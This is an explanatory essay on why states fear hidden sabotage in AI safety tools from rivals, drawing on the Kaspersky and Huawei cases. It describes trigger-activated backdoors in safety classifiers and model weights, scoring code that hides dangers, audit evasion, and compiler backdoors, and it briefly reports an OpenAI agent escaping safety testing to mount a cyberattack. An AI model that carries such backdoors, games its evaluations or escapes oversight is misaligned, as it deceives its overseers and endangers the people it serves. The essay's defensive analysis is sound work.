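# Fear of hidden sabotage in AI safety tools and models supplied by a rival state

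## Safety tools from a rival and what could be hidden in them

AI safety tools are programs and models that developers use to keep an AI system from doing harm, or to measure how much harm it could do. Many are free to download, including from other countries. A government may still refuse a tool from a rival state because it fears that the supplier has hidden something harmful inside. Similar fears about other technology had already led Western governments to shut out the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and to exclude the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from many networks.

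The question has become practical because the United States and China are discussing AI safety again. In September 2026 they agreed to continue their talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Each side still mistrusts the other. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A government that is suspicious of the talks is unlikely to be less suspicious of the other side's code.

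### Three free tools

Suppose the national AI program of one country (the receiving state) is about to deploy a large language model in government ministries, and a rival (the supplying state) offers the program a safety classifier, some evaluation code and a model already trained to behave safely, all for free. The offer is realistic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a free Chinese classifier from Alibaba's Qwen Team, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced an American one that is also free. The British government has given away its evaluation software, Inspect, since 2024.

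A safety classifier checks another model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Developers traditionally make one by collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text and training a model to tell them apart. A corrupted classifier would work properly nearly all the time but let through the inputs that the supplier had chosen. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, includes such a classifier. The researchers trained a model to label harmful requests "unsafe" unless they contained a trigger, an input that activates a hidden function. It was trained to label harmful requests with the trigger, and all harmless requests, "safe". Anyone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would have seen a decent classifier.

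Evaluation code runs tests on a model and reports how capable or how safe it is. With Inspect, a researcher sets up a multi-step task, lets the model attempt it, scores the attempt and keeps detailed logs. Changing a few lines of the scoring code would be enough to under-report a danger, for instance by recording that a model failed the task whenever it gave working instructions for making a pathogen. Other changes could send the logs to the supplying state, which would learn from them what its rival's unreleased models can do.

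The last item in the offer is aligned weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, and they are called aligned when the developer has already trained the model to behave safely. Such a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden function that someone adds on purpose and that acts only under a condition they chose. The model would be helpful and harmless until its trigger appeared, perhaps a date or the name of a ministry, and would then act for the supplier. It might write a security hole into a program or stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models many times, so the worry has a technical basis even where nobody has caught a state doing it.

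### What counts as hidden sabotage

Hidden sabotage is a function that the supplier has deliberately put into a tool, has concealed, and can use against whoever runs the tool. Purpose and concealment both matter in this definition because tools also fail their users for many other reasons. The US Defense Department's contract clause *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022) uses a similar idea, defining the risk as an adversary's potential to sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it to surveil, disrupt or degrade its use.

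Some failures in safety tools are unintentional. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested Llama Guard, a classifier from the American company Meta, on Taiwanese prompts. It missed 58 of the unsafe ones, or 43.6%. Roughly 69% of the misses used a mock-innocent question format from Taiwanese internet slang, which is scarce in common collections of Chinese text. Nothing suggests that Meta intended the classifier to miss these prompts.

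Political bias can be deliberate without being hidden. In the same test, Qwen3Guard on its strict setting wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The Qwen Team openly lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among its categories of harm, but it defines them as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures, a definition that a neutral statement does not easily fit. The bias appears without a trigger, so anyone who tests the classifier on political prompts will find it.

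Spying takes information and leaves the tool working. For example, the operator of a hosted classifier could keep a copy of every prompt that a foreign ministry sends for checking. The Defense Department's clause also covers surveillance, and the categories overlap, since a supplier can spy by planting a function in evaluation code that secretly sends back its logs.

Depending on a commercial supplier can cause problems even when nothing is hidden in the product. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, ran into this while containing a cyberattack by a rogue OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing. According to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, the guardrails on closed American models were too strict for the work, so the company used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The American suppliers had decided what their models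 would help with, and Hugging Face could not change those limits.

A receiver will often struggle to tell an accidental flaw from a planted one, because a test shows how a tool behaves but not what its maker intended. If Llama Guard had come from a rival, an inspector might well have suspected a trigger, because most of the prompts it missed contain the same phrase. An inspector could just as easily make the opposite mistake, since a saboteur could pass off a planted weakness as a gap in the training data.

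### How much the receiver must take on trust

Open code is source code that the receiving state can read, change and compile itself. Its engineers can look for hidden functions instead of taking the supplier's word that there are none.

Reproducibility means that another party can start from the supplier's materials and arrive at the same result. The Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* summarizes this as "different team, same experimental setup". In software, a reproducible build always produces an identical program file from the same source. Reproducible training produces the same model, or one close enough to compare.

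Independent re-derivation means making one's own version of a tool from the published idea, with one's own code, data and base model. The reviewing guidelines of FSE, a software engineering conference, likewise put results obtained without any of the original authors' materials in a separate grade.

The form a tool arrives in determines which of these a receiver can use. The list below orders the forms from least to most trust required.

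1. A written method, such as a paper on how to train a classifier. The receiver writes and trains everything itself and only has to worry that the idea has a weakness known to the supplier.
2. Source code. Engineers can read it, but they have to trust their own reading, and that gets harder as the code grows.
3. Training data. People can read this too, in principle. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million samples, which nobody is going to read with care, and other Qwen models produced many of the labels, so a flaw in those models could pass into the data.
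4. A compiled program. Specialists can take machine code apart, slowly, and may miss things. If the source comes with it and the build is reproducible, the program demands little more trust than the source does.
5. Weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers as one reads code, so the receiver has to rely mostly on tests. It does run them on its own machines with its own software, and the numbers cannot send anything abroad by themselves.
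6. A hosted service. The receiver sees only the answers. The supplier sees every query, can change the model overnight, and can treat one customer differently from another.

The middle of this order is debatable, and a tool's use matters as well as its form. A classifier may output only a single word, in which case the worst it can do is give a wrong verdict. A model that writes code or operates other software has equally unreadable weights but can do damage in many more ways.

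A supplier can also reduce the trust required by releasing more of what went into making a model. The UK government's announcement of Inspect, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, praised GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, three projects that publish their training data, code, weights and partly trained versions together. A receiver with all of these and enough computing power could repeat the training and compare the results. OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets the user write the policy that the model applies and read the model's reasoning. The user, rather than the supplier, then decides what counts as a violation, but the weights that apply the policy remain as opaque as before.

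### Which safety work rivals could share

The same fear would apply if rivals built safety tools together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of such cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, or expose secrets about other strategic technology. It could also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by inserting a backdoor into a shared system.

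They then weighed these risks in four areas of work. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification mechanisms are technical means of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluations are methods for testing models. Infrastructure is shared computers and software, including platforms like Inspect.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for deliberate harm |
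|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals because they record what all sides already know and involve no direct work on AI systems, although states do sometimes bend standards to their own advantage. Verification research is also well suited because the parties can agree beforehand on what a mechanism will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are harder to cooperate on because testing a model for skill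 with biological weapons or cyberattacks draws on sensitive knowledge, the techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it, and joint testing may require access to a partner's systems. Infrastructure has so many uses that a partner could put it to harmful ones or tamper with it.

The last column matters most to someone worried about sabotage, and there verification does no better than evaluations, though it does better on the other risks. The particular danger is what Bucknall and colleagues call "verification backdoors", in which a state helps design the mechanism that will check its compliance with an agreement and covertly builds in a way to fake the result. They propose developing such mechanisms as open-source software, with large bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report flaws).

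The ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results, and none is specific to finished classifiers or aligned weights. The bounty proposal seems strongest for code, where a patient outsider can find the offending lines, but it is less clear how well it would work for weights. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of how to audit text classifiers, recommends restricting access to audit scores, because an attacker who can see the audit's prompts or scores could adapt to evade it. Openness about the inspection may therefore help detect sabotage in code but make it harder to detect in weights.

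### What refusal costs

Turning down the rival's tool keeps out any backdoors in it, but without the tool the receiver may deploy a less safe model. In the test by Chu and colleagues, an operator in Taiwan that rejected Qwen3Guard because of its origin and used Llama Guard unmodified would have missed more than four in ten unsafe prompts. Qwen3Guard's strict setting caught a large share of them, but it also raised political false alarms.

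Chu and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, retrained Llama Guard on 16,267 local samples using a single graphics processor, after which it missed only 6%. A version trained on 1,078 samples did almost as well overall. But they adapted Meta's model rather than building their own independently, so the result still depends on Meta's weights. Taiwan can probably accept that, but a state that regards the United States as its rival would still have to worry about what might be hidden in those weights.

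Building a classifier from scratch is a bigger job. OpenAI says gathering enough training examples is time-consuming and costly, and the Qwen Team had its own base models as well as its million samples. Running a classifier can also take a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. The receiver would have to supply that computing power whether or not it accepted the rival's tool.

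A receiving state that turns down a rival's evaluation code mostly loses time, because it has to build its own. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), which makes the Inspect evaluation framework, writes in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that it spent two years building its technical stack. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". States can run serious evaluations at home, and China has begun to do so. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including American ones, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. A receiving state that starts later will deploy models with weaker tests, or none, until its own are ready.

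Hugging Face could turn to a Chinese model when the American ones were unsuitable. An agency banned from using any of the rival's models would have had to contain the same attack without it.

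## The exclusion of Kaspersky antivirus software

Kaspersky is a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. In 2017, when about 400 million people worldwide were using its antivirus software, the US government ordered its own agencies to stop using it. In 2024 the government banned the software's sale to anyone in the United States. The case is relevant to AI safety tools because antivirus software inspects what reaches a computer and blocks what it flags as dangerous, much as a safety classifier does for a model.

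### Why antivirus software needs so much access

An antivirus program compares files with signatures, patterns that identify known malicious software, and monitors running programs for suspicious behaviour. Malware can hide anywhere, so the antivirus program must be able to read everything. Part of it usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because malware in the kernel could otherwise hide from any program outside it.

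Antivirus software needs constant updates because criminals keep writing new malware. The supplier regularly sends out new signatures and occasionally replaces the program's own code. Customers who join the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's cloud service, also send Kaspersky suspicious files for analysis. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), the service can also collect a computer's location, its running applications and some of the websites its user visits. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious and can change the criteria daily.

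All of this is normal for antivirus software, and a hostile supplier could abuse all of it. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), a brief from its court fight with Kaspersky, lists the possibilities. Russian agents could send malicious code disguised as a security update, copy almost any file on the pretext that it needed checking, or hold back an update that a customer needed. The last method is the hardest to catch because it adds nothing to the computer. The antivirus program works normally except that it fails to recognise one piece of malware, and a corrupted safety classifier would behave the same way.

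### From federal agencies to the whole country

According to the government's brief, the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, began taking Kaspersky off its lists of approved vendors in July 2017. That did not remove copies already in use, and on 13 September the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove them. Its directive, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find any Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. At 90 days they had to start removing them, unless the department changed its mind. The order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The department's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave the company 45 days to reply. Kaspersky complained that it had offered the department information in July, got a polite acknowledgement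 in August, and then heard nothing more until it was notified of the directive.

The search turned up rather little. Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, told a House hearing that November that 94% of agencies had reported, and about 15% of those had found Kaspersky products (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). She thought the software had often come bundled with other purchases, such as new computers, so agencies may not have known they were buying it.

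Congress then went further in section 1634 of the defence authorization act for 2018, which barred every federal agency from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The ban took effect in October 2018 and covered embedded code, which had previously been left out.

Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in November 2018. The central question in Judge Tatel's opinion, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), was whether the ban was a punishment or a precaution. Tatel found that the ban reasonably balanced the burden on the company against the security of federal computers, and noted that everyone else could still buy the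 software. The court did not find that Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence, and its reasoning did not require that finding.

Private customers could still buy Kaspersky software until 2024. After an investigation that began with a Justice Department referral in 2021, the Commerce Department prohibited new sales from 20 July 2024 and signature and code updates from 29 September. Without updates, existing copies became steadily less useful. The department exempted threat intelligence, training and consulting that were purely informational. This is consistent with the fear of spying and sabotage, because a written report about hackers does not give the supplier access to the customer's files and cannot be changed after delivery.

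Germany took a milder step between the two American bans. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its Federal Office for Information Security advised organisations to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. The office reasoned that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself, be forced to, or be used for them without knowing it. Kaspersky asked a court in Cologne to stop the warning and lost, then lost again on appeal. The British cybersecurity agency also thought that the risk had "materially changed". In a statement quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs*, it noted that Russian companies already had legal duties to assist the security service, and that the pressure to do so might grow in wartime. Both agencies were worried about the likely behaviour of the Russian government,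 which the invasion had changed, so neither had to find anything new in the code.

### The argument, premise by premise

The American documents span seven years and three branches of government, but they make much the same argument:

1. Russian law can compel Kaspersky to help the security services, and Russia has shown that it is willing and able to attack American networks.
2. Kaspersky's software has privileged access to the computers it runs on.
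3. An update can change what the software does at any time.
4. The government therefore does not have to prove that the software has done harm before removing it.

The legal claim has drawn the most detailed argument. The government relied on Peter Maggs, an American expert on Russian law. According to a summary of his report in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) obliges Kaspersky to assist FSB officers in their duties, including intelligence work. Kaspersky commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a law professor at Uppsala University. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober*, he disagreed with Maggs about several powers, arguing that the special duties of communications providers do not apply to an antivirus company and that the law on investigations does not oblige private firms to install FSB equipment.

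On the main point, though, Hober agreed with the government. He wrote that Article 15 of the FSB law obliges private enterprises to assist the FSB if it asks, in the circumstances and on the conditions the law sets. Kaspersky published a summary of his findings stating that the FSB may ask for cooperation but that the company "is not obliged" to give it, which is hard to reconcile with what Hober wrote. When the Commerce Department raised the same point, Kaspersky did not dispute that it has to comply with FSB requests.

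Hober also stressed that FSB requests must stay within the service's legal powers, and that those affected can appeal to prosecutors and courts. A foreign government has little reason to rely on these safeguards, because it fears that the FSB would make a secret request about foreign computers and that nobody able to appeal would learn of it.

The legal premise holds, but not only for Russia, since many states can compel their companies to hand over data. Readers discussing *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024), a blog post by the American security expert Bruce Schneier, brought up Lavabit, an American email provider that closed in 2013 after the US government demanded its encryption keys. From Washington's point of view, Russia is different because it is an adversary. A Russian ministry could make the same case against an American antivirus program, and China has taken its own measures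 against foreign security software.

Nobody seriously disputes that the software has deep access. The Commerce Department goes slightly too far in writing that antivirus software "necessarily" operates in the kernel, because Apple has given security products on its computers a way to work outside it since 2019. Those products still need to read the user's files, which is enough for spying. Like the premise about the law, the premise about access is not specific to Kaspersky. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, wrote in the memo Schneier linked to that all antivirus software has "persistent, invasive access" to customers' data.

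Two events in 2024 showed that a company that controls a program's updates can control what runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July, the day before the ban on new Kaspersky sales took effect, CrowdStrike, a trusted American security company, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours by sending out a faulty update. In September, as Kaspersky's own cut-off approached, its software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the handover and emailed customers about it, but some were still surprised to find a program they had never chosen.

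The risk of getting caught gives Kaspersky a good reason not to send a malicious update in peacetime. Such an update leaves evidence on the computers that receive it, and professional researchers outside the company analyze antivirus programs. If they caught Kaspersky sending one, the company would probably lose most of its foreign business. This deterrent is weaker if the attack goes to only a handful of computers, and weaker still in a war, when a government might be willing to sacrifice a company for one successful operation.

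Tatel wrote that Congress need not "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences" before removing the software. He pointed to a "not insignificant probability" that it could compromise federal systems and to the scale of the harm if it did. This reasoning seems right but incomplete. Proof of sabotage may arrive only after the damage is done, but no public document estimates the probability, and the conclusion also depends heavily on how much the government would lose by going without the product. The US government lost little. NASA had used a rival product from Symantec as standard since 2010, and the Defense Department had licences for both Symantec and McAfee. The argument would be weaker for a tool that had no good substitute.

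The argument also leaves an honest supplier with little defense, because a clean record doesn't help if past conduct is irrelevant. Kaspersky objected that Congress should have passed a general law covering every security company with Russian ties. Tatel answered that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first, and that Kaspersky had not named any other product as open to abuse as its own.

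### What the public evidence of misuse amounts to

The most serious allegation concerns files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the United States. In October 2017 the New York Times reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's antivirus software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, repeated the report at the November hearing and said the hackers had stolen classified documents from at least one NSA employee who had the software on a home computer.

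Kaspersky said in its own account that autumn that its software had detected NSA hacking tools on a home computer in 2014, as it would any other malware, and had uploaded the archive containing them. It said that Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, ordered the archive deleted when an analyst realised what it was, and that the company gave the files to nobody. It added that the user had at one point switched off the antivirus program and installed pirated software containing a backdoor, so others could have taken the files.

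No public evidence settles which account is right. The newspaper's account is compatible with Russian intelligence exploiting the company's systems without its knowledge. But even in Kaspersky's account, an ordinary scan sent secret American files from a private home to a Russian company, though no one at the company intended it.

The other evidence is weaker. ODNI's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023) accuses former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky, including its founder, of giving current officers data that identifies clients. This is an allegation of actual misuse, but the one-page document offers no support for it. At the 2017 hearing, Manfra said that her department was still checking what had passed through the affected federal systems and had so far found no cause for concern.

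The day after the directive, Kaspersky (2017) wrote, "No credible evidence has been presented publicly." In its *Complaint* (2017), the company argued that the department had relied overwhelmingly on uncorroborated news reports. In a second lawsuit, it cited testimony by the department's own officials that there was no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach. The department filed classified material in a separate annex but maintained that the unclassified record was enough. In her written testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive* (2017), Manfra called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust" and said that the department lacked the necessary trust.

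Kaspersky is right that nothing on the public record shows it to be a willing accomplice, but the government's case never depended on its being one. Lawyers for the Department of Homeland Security wrote that Russia could exploit the software "with or without the company's cooperation".

### What Kaspersky opened to inspection

In October 2017, a month after the directive, Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative. The company opened a review centre in Zurich the following year and later added others in Europe, Asia and the Americas. At these centres, governments and business customers can examine the source code of the main products, along with updates and the rules for detecting threats. They can also have the code compiled and compare the result with the program that customers download. This check works properly only if the build is reproducible. Kaspersky also began storing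 and processing suspicious files from users in Europe, North America and several other regions at data centres in Switzerland. It hired outside auditors to examine how it develops and releases its antivirus databases and how it protects data.

This was a serious effort, and few of its competitors offered as much. Each measure answers a real question but leaves another one open.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
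|---|---|---|
| Source code review | Reviewers found no hidden function in the version they read | Flaws they missed, and every later version |
| Compiling and comparing | The product matches the code under review | The next update |
| Data centres in Switzerland | Customers' files sit outside Russia | Access by staff in Russia |
| Outside audits | The company followed its procedures during the audit | Whether it will keep them, or obey an order to break them |

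Kaspersky offered the Commerce Department further safeguards in January 2024, including changes to its American operations and staffing, but the department rejected them all. The department's detailed assessment is in a confidential appendix, but the published determination gives the main reasons. The department reasoned that new staff in America would make little difference while employees abroad, including in Russia, could still access the systems. Kaspersky's data rules were internal policies that its leaders could change at will, and its engineers could bypass them by designing weaknesses into the source code.

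The department raised two more objections that a code review could not resolve. First, Kaspersky knows which computers run which software and often learns of new vulnerabilities before the public does, so it could pass this information to Russian hackers instead of planting malware itself. Second, none of Kaspersky's proposals addressed the risk that it would deliberately withhold malware signatures.

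The department also observed that no proposal was "completely effective", alone or in combination. If that was the standard, no supplier could have met it, including CrowdStrike. The department presumably demanded more of Kaspersky because it trusted the company less. That is reasonable, but it means technical safeguards were never likely to determine the outcome.

Kaspersky made one offer that addressed the update problem. It proposed that a third party verify its products, software updates and detection rules, according to a July 2024 article in The Register that a reader quoted under Schneier's post. Kaspersky said the Commerce Department had snubbed the idea. In principle, a reviewer who approved every update before release could stop a malicious one, but the review would have to be fast because customers would stay exposed to new malware until it was finished. Withheld signatures would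 be harder to police. A reviewer might notice that one customer was missing an update by comparing what different customers receive, but this comparison would not reveal a signature that Kaspersky withheld from everyone.

Reviewing Kaspersky's updates would not have changed who could give the company orders. Leaving Russia might have, and Kaspersky argued in court that Congress could have required this instead of imposing a ban. Tatel replied that it would merely replace one burden with another. The move would also have been an enormous undertaking, since much of the software was developed in Russia and the founder lived there. According to Lawfare, Kaspersky's ties to the Russian state have grown stronger since the invasion of Ukraine.

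An inspector can examine only the current version of a program. The American government feared later versions, which Kaspersky might write under orders from the Russian government. A state that uses a rival's hosted safety classifier would face the same risk. If it downloads the weights instead, it can test one version, keep it, and refuse all others, and no order from the rival government can then alter that copy. Anything already hidden in the copy would remain. The copy would also become less effective as people found new ways to get harmful requests past it, just as antivirus software does when criminals write new malware. The state would eventually have to retrain the classifier itself or get a new version from the supplier and inspect that one from the beginning.

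## The British inspection of Huawei's source code

Kaspersky opened its source code to review only after the US government had ordered its agencies to remove the company's software. Britain, by contrast, allowed in products from Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and internet networks. From 2010, a permanent team of engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined those products to see whether they were safe. The team's overseers published much of what it found.

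Huawei's equipment was already in Britain's telephone network when the inspections began. BT, the former telephone monopoly, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply its new national network. BT signed the contract in 2005 and began installing the equipment in 2007. According to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies for Parliament, officials did not tell ministers about the security question until 2006. They knew the government had the power to intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too great. In 2008 the Security Service told the committee that China might in theory exploit weaknesses in the equipment to get into BT's network. Huawei then won business from other operators, and in 2010 the government asked it to set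 up an inspection centre.

### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to Huawei, which paid for it and employed its staff. It had 22 staff at the start of 2013 and 39 by the end of 2019. Staff had to pass the same vetting as members of the intelligence services to work there permanently. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the centre's technical work, and its cybersecurity arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later took over this role.

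The committee disliked this arrangement. Its members had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and they recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects and had more influence over its engineers in China than outsiders would. The committee accepted that this might improve Huawei's engineering but did not think it gave any extra protection against deliberate weaknesses.

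Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, reviewed the centre later that year and sided with GCHQ. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he pointed out that Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. But he recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre. The Oversight Board began work in 2014, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Government departments and network operators filled most of the other seats, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

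Huawei's employees produced the most damaging public evidence about its products, and the board, including its Huawei members, approved the reports unanimously. The fear that Huawei would inspect itself too leniently was therefore wrong.

Deciding who should be told about a flaw was harder. From 2012 the centre reported its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, because Huawei had to write the fix. But if Huawei was passing secrets to Chinese intelligence, these reports could also reveal unfixed flaws in the British network to Chinese intelligence. The centre could delay sharing the full details of a nationally significant flaw, and it did so in 2019.

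### Matching source code to the product

The inspectors read source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine-code files that a compiler produces from source code. A supplier could show inspectors one program and ship another, so clean source code is little evidence that a telephone mast is safe unless the binary in the mast was compiled from that code.

The centre took years just to get the right source code. Huawei began releasing all the necessary types of code only in March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened. The inspectors had first tried to match code to products in 2011, but staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

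The inspectors wanted to run a test called binary equivalence. They build a product from source code in Banbury and compare the result with the binary that Huawei built in China and released to customers. The two need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain any difference, such as a date that the compiler inserted.

The test kept failing because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, engineers on both sides had put a great deal of effort into four trial products but could rebuild only one. None of the British operators could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

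The board explained the problem in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and several copies of the same tools. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input. Different components carried the same version number. The NCSC and the centre decided that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep trying to get individual products through the test.

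In its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the board reported that the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC still doubted that this improvement would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project for Britain. The centre also had too much to inspect. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. Huawei said they all came from its worldwide product line but had not shown this, so the British could not rely on inspections elsewhere.

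### How a reproducible build works

Good engineering would have spared the inspectors most of this. With a reproducible build, the comparison takes five steps:

1. The supplier fixes one version of the source code and gives it to the receiver.
2. The supplier also hands over the recipe: the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and the settings it used.
3. Engineers remove anything that makes the output vary. Common culprits are the time of day, the name of the folder, the order in which a disk lists its files, and random numbers.
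4. The receiver follows the recipe on its own machines.
5. The receiver computes a hash of its binary and of the one in the network. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, so matching hashes mean identical files.

If the hashes match, the receiver knows that its inspectors have been reading the right source code. A mismatch may mean that somebody has tampered with the product, but it can also have a harmless cause, such as a date recorded during the build. Huawei's builds produced so many harmless differences that a malicious one would have been hard to notice. Builds can be made reproducible at scale. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, has worked on this since 2013 and can now reproduce the great majority of its many thousands of packages.

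A match between the software built from the inspected source code and the software Huawei supplies does not make the source code safe. The oversight board warned that it "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". An attacker can still put malicious code into the source files that everyone builds from, as happened with XZ Utils in 2024. If the supplier and the receiver use the same compiler, they are also both trusting that compiler.

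### A backdoor that no source code contains

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the compiler problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write it in the language that it compiles, so they use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

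1. The attacker adds a login trick to the compiler's source code. When the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker also adds a copying trick. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it puts both tricks into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, which gives a tampered binary, and then restores the original, clean source code.
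4. Anyone who now uses the tampered binary to compile the clean source code gets another tampered compiler, and anyone who uses it to compile the password program gets the backdoor.

An inspector could read every line of both programs without finding anything. A reproducible build would not help either, because the supplier and the receiver would use the same tampered compiler and get the same infected file. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." If he was right, reading the source code could not make a rival's software acceptable.

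David A. Wheeler, an American computer security researcher, published an answer in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. In his method, diverse double-compiling, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different maker, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. The final binary should be identical to the suspect one.

To see why, suppose a compiler's source code, S, has three instructions: read, translate and write. S also specifies that the compiler should turn these instructions into the codes 1, 2 and 3, so an honest binary of this compiler is 1-2-3. The supplier's binary might instead be 1-2-3-9, where 9 is a hidden instruction to add another 9 whenever it compiles S. The tester's own compiler, T, turns the same three instructions into the codes 4, 5 and 6, which work equally well on the computer.

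| Step | Supplier's compiler is honest | Supplier's compiler is tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Binary that the supplier delivers | 1-2-3 | 1-2-3-9 |
| Supplier's compiler compiles S | 1-2-3 | 1-2-3-9 |
| T compiles S | 4-5-6 | 4-5-6 |
| The 4-5-6 compiler compiles S | 1-2-3 | 1-2-3 |
| Final result against the supplier's binary | Identical | Different |

Compiling S with the supplier's own compiler does not expose tampering, because a tampered compiler reproduces itself. The 4-5-6 compiler has completely different code from the supplier's, so one round of compiling is not enough. But it follows the instructions in S, so when it compiles S it writes the codes 1, 2 and 3, and it has no hidden instruction to pass on.

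The method requires that T can compile S and does not contain the same hidden trick, and that the suspect compiler gives the same output every time. People still have to read S, because the test shows only that the binary corresponds to it. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under such conditions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one corrupted for the test.

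Mistrust between states helps here, because a Chinese compiler and an American one are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. A receiving state could therefore use its own as the trusted compiler, T. It could test a rival's evaluation code this way, which is ordinary software. Model weights are not compiled, so the nearest equivalent is to repeat the training run.

The inspectors in Banbury could not use the method because some of Huawei's compilers did not give consistent output. There is no public evidence that anyone carried out Thompson's attack on Huawei's products, but the inspectors had no good way to rule it out.

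### Hundreds of flaws and limited assurance

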